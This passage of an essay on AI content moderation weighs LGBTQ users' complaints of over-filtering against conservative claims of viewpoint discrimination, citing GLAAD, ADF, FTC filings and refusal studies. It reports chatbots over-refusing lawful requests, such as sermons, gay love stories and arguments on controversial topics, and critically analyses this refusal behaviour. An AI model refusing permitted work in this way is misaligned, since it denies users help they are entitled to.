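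Some apparent improvements have the same effect as raising the cut-off. Suppose the developer retrains the classifier and every post on queer topics, harmless or abusive, now scores 0.3 lower. At a cut-off of 0.5, the new version removes exactly the same posts on these topics as the old one did at 0.8. The developer could truthfully announce an 87% reduction in false positives, although four times as much abuse now gets through. To find out whether a new classifier is better, an auditor can set both versions to miss the same amount of abuse and compare how many harmless posts each removes.

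A platform can also pay people to review the uncertain cases. In the example, 1,470 posts score between 0.5 and 0.8. If reviewers judged 90% of both the harmless and the abusive ones correctly, the platform would lose 297 harmless posts in total and let through 130 abusive ones, which is much better than either cut-off alone. The review would take about 25 hours at a minute per post.

### What GLAAD wants

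In its 2026 report, GLAAD recommends that companies keep their moderation up to date with new slurs, coded insults and mass-reporting campaigns without suppressing legitimate LGBTQ speech or identity terms. GLAAD wants trained people to make the final decision wherever there is potential for harm. It also asks developers to train models on data that reflects LGBTQ people's lives, consult LGBTQ experts early, collect as little data as possible on users' identities, and let independent researchers study their systems.

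LGBTQ people seem to want moderation that is both less biased and more protective. In a 2025 survey by the advocacy group LGBT Tech, which GLAAD cites, 71% of LGBTQ adults in the United States were concerned about AI bias in content moderation, and 65% hoped that improved moderation tools would protect LGBTQ users.

These aims are compatible where better classifiers or more reviewers are available. GLAAD gives less guidance for cases where they aren't. It sets no target error rates and doesn't say how much harmless speech a platform should wrongly remove to catch one more abusive post. The human review it demands is a credible solution for social media, but a chatbot user can't wait for a person to review a reply.

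In the report's opening letter, GLAAD's president, Sarah Kate Ellis, writes that "neutrality is no longer an option." In context, she is asking technology leaders to make deliberate efforts to build safe products, though conservative critics have seized on the line. GLAAD does take sides on some questions in the report. It objects to presenting conversion therapy as one view among several, and argues that following the medical consensus is a matter of accuracy rather than ideology.

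### The viewpoint objection

Alliance Defending Freedom (ADF), a Christian legal organisation, makes the conservative case most directly in a May 2025 letter to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection regulator. *ADF submits comment to FTC outlining extensive examples of Big Tech censorship* (2025) quotes the letter's argument that bans on "hate speech" and "misinformation" create "systemic risks of viewpoint discrimination". ADF argues that the rules are so vague and subjective that companies can use them to punish mainstream conservative and religious beliefs. In one example, it accuses the ticketing company Eventbrite of cancelling ticket sales for talks on subjects including gender dysphoria.

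The letter is about technology platforms in general and predates GLAAD's report by a year, but its objection applies easily to language models too. If a company adopted a firm policy against anti-LGBTQ content, a classifier might flag the statement "I believe marriage is between a man and a woman" as hate, and the model would refuse to help a believer with a sermon.

In February 2024, The Future of Free Speech's *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI* reported that most of the chatbots it tested refused more than 40% of prompts asking for arguments in favour of controversial statements, including some about transgender women. It also cited what it called anecdotal evidence that the chatbots were generally willing to argue one side of an issue but not the other. Refusals had declined by 2025, when Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues, from the same think tank, put 64 lawful but controversial prompts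 to each of eight newer models.

In July 2025 the Trump administration acted on a similar complaint with the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The order lists "transgenderism" among the concepts the administration objects to. It permits ideological judgments that the user asks for, so a model that wrote a transgender love story on request should comply with the order. A supplier worried about losing its contract might still steer the model away from transgender topics altogether. Nobody seems to have measured whether this has happened.

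The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (July 2026) goes beyond government purchases. It argues that a company may be deceiving consumers if it steers a model's output contrary to their reasonable expectations, though truthfully disclosing the model's aims might prevent this. It gives the example of a developer who trains a model to correct supposed "historical injustices" in the facts. GLAAD asks for training data that corrects "historical legacies of censorship, exclusion, and systemic bias". A developer who restored harmless lesbian forum posts that a word list had deleted would be following GLAAD's advice, and could reasonably say that this made the model more accurate. The FTC might disagree if the developer also chose which views in those posts to keep.

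### Replies to the objection

The digital rights groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026) replied to the FTC that there is no neutral model to return to. They point out that a model straight out of pretraining is not much use, and that every later step requires someone to choose which replies are better. A model that avoids homosexuality therefore reflects a choice as much as one that discusses it freely. The groups also argue that only individual statements can be judged accurate or inaccurate, not a chatbot's behaviour as a whole.

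The legal argument against regulating ideological distortion in model outputs is that the First Amendment restrains the government and protects private companies. A regulator that decided which outputs were distorted would itself be discriminating between viewpoints. The Future of Free Speech's *Comments to the Federal Trade Commission* (2026) likewise treats a model's outputs as protected expression. FIRE, the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, argues that policing social media would also be difficult in practice, because the government would need its own official definition of hate speech to check whether a platform applies its hate speech rules consistently.

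This is a strong reply to the FTC, but it gives no guidance on what companies ought to do and doesn't help queer users with over-filtering. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF rely partly on *Hurley*, the 1995 case in which the organisers of a Boston parade won the right to exclude an Irish-American gay group. The same principle would probably protect a company whose chatbot declined to write gay love stories.

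Other groups, writing about social media, defend moderation itself. The Lawyers' Committee (2025), an American civil rights organisation, argues that platforms must be able to remove content that harms Black people and other people of color, and that community guidelines amount to promises to users. The human rights organisation ARTICLE 19 (2025) says that equating moderation with censorship is too simple, because international law may require limits on incitement to violence or discrimination. It also wants companies to moderate consistently and let users appeal.

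The two sides agree more about vague rules than they admit. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues found that only one of the eight companies they studied, Mistral AI, stated precisely which groups its hate speech policy protects. Google's policy only bars users from engaging in "hatred or hate speech". A rule like that leaves the decision to a classifier, which could block either a traditional sermon or a drag queen's joke. GLAAD also wants clear public policies.

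Much of the help that over-filtering denies queer users has little to do with viewpoints. A chatbot that helps write a toast for two grooms isn't endorsing a view of its own, and the same is true when it helps a pastor write a sermon. Fixing refusal triggers might help both kinds of user, because a model that is oversensitive to the word "transgender" may refuse to help with a lawful argument about women's sport as well as a coming-out letter.

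The harder disagreements concern what counts as abuse and what a model should say when a user asks for facts. In their discussion of disinformation, Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues suggest a useful distinction between factual questions and requests for posts that argue a position. A company can reasonably have its model answer factual questions with the most reliable information available, but it needs a much better reason to refuse to write a post. By that standard, a chatbot should tell a worried parent who asks about conversion therapy that medical organisations reject it, but could still help a student write a debate speech defending it. GLAAD might object to helping with the speech, and Alliance Defending Freedom might object to the answer given to the parent.

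### Stricter settings for families, schools and countries

Parents and schools may want a stricter chatbot for reasons unrelated to queer people. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues accept that strict controls are often appropriate for chatbots with a narrow purpose. Adjustable settings avoid the need for one cut-off that suits everyone, so a school can have a cautious homework helper without imposing the same limits on a novelist.

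Adjustable filters work well only if their categories are sound. If a filter gives a boy's question about asking another boy to a dance a "sexual" score of 0.4, and a girl's question about asking a boy 0.1, both get through at a cut-off of 0.5. If a school lowers the cut-off to 0.3 to keep out explicit material, the filter blocks the boy's question but not the girl's. Users of the standard version would never notice this inequality. Developers therefore need to test paired prompts like these at every setting they offer, including those meant for children.

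Some parents would want the boy's question blocked because he is asking about a boy. A setting for that would deliberately treat gay and straight teenagers differently, rather than limit sexual content. Better technology can't resolve the conflict between the parent's wishes and the child's interests. GLAAD suggests that a chatbot could help someone practise what to say before coming out, and a teenager with such a parent may have few other people to practise with.

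The same conflict is more dangerous when a government chooses the setting. By GLAAD's count, more than 60 countries criminalise same-sex relationships. A country-specific filter would at least keep one government's demands from affecting users elsewhere. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), from the Oversight Board that Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, suggests that restrictions can spread without such a filter. The board found that the models it tested were more than twice as likely to refuse to criticise repressive leaders and governments, and it warns that apps built on these models could spread restrictions on speech around the world. That research concerned political speech, not queer content. But a country-specific filter doesn't help a gay man living in one of the countries that criminalise same-sex relationships, and it could put him in danger if it logs his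 blocked questions.
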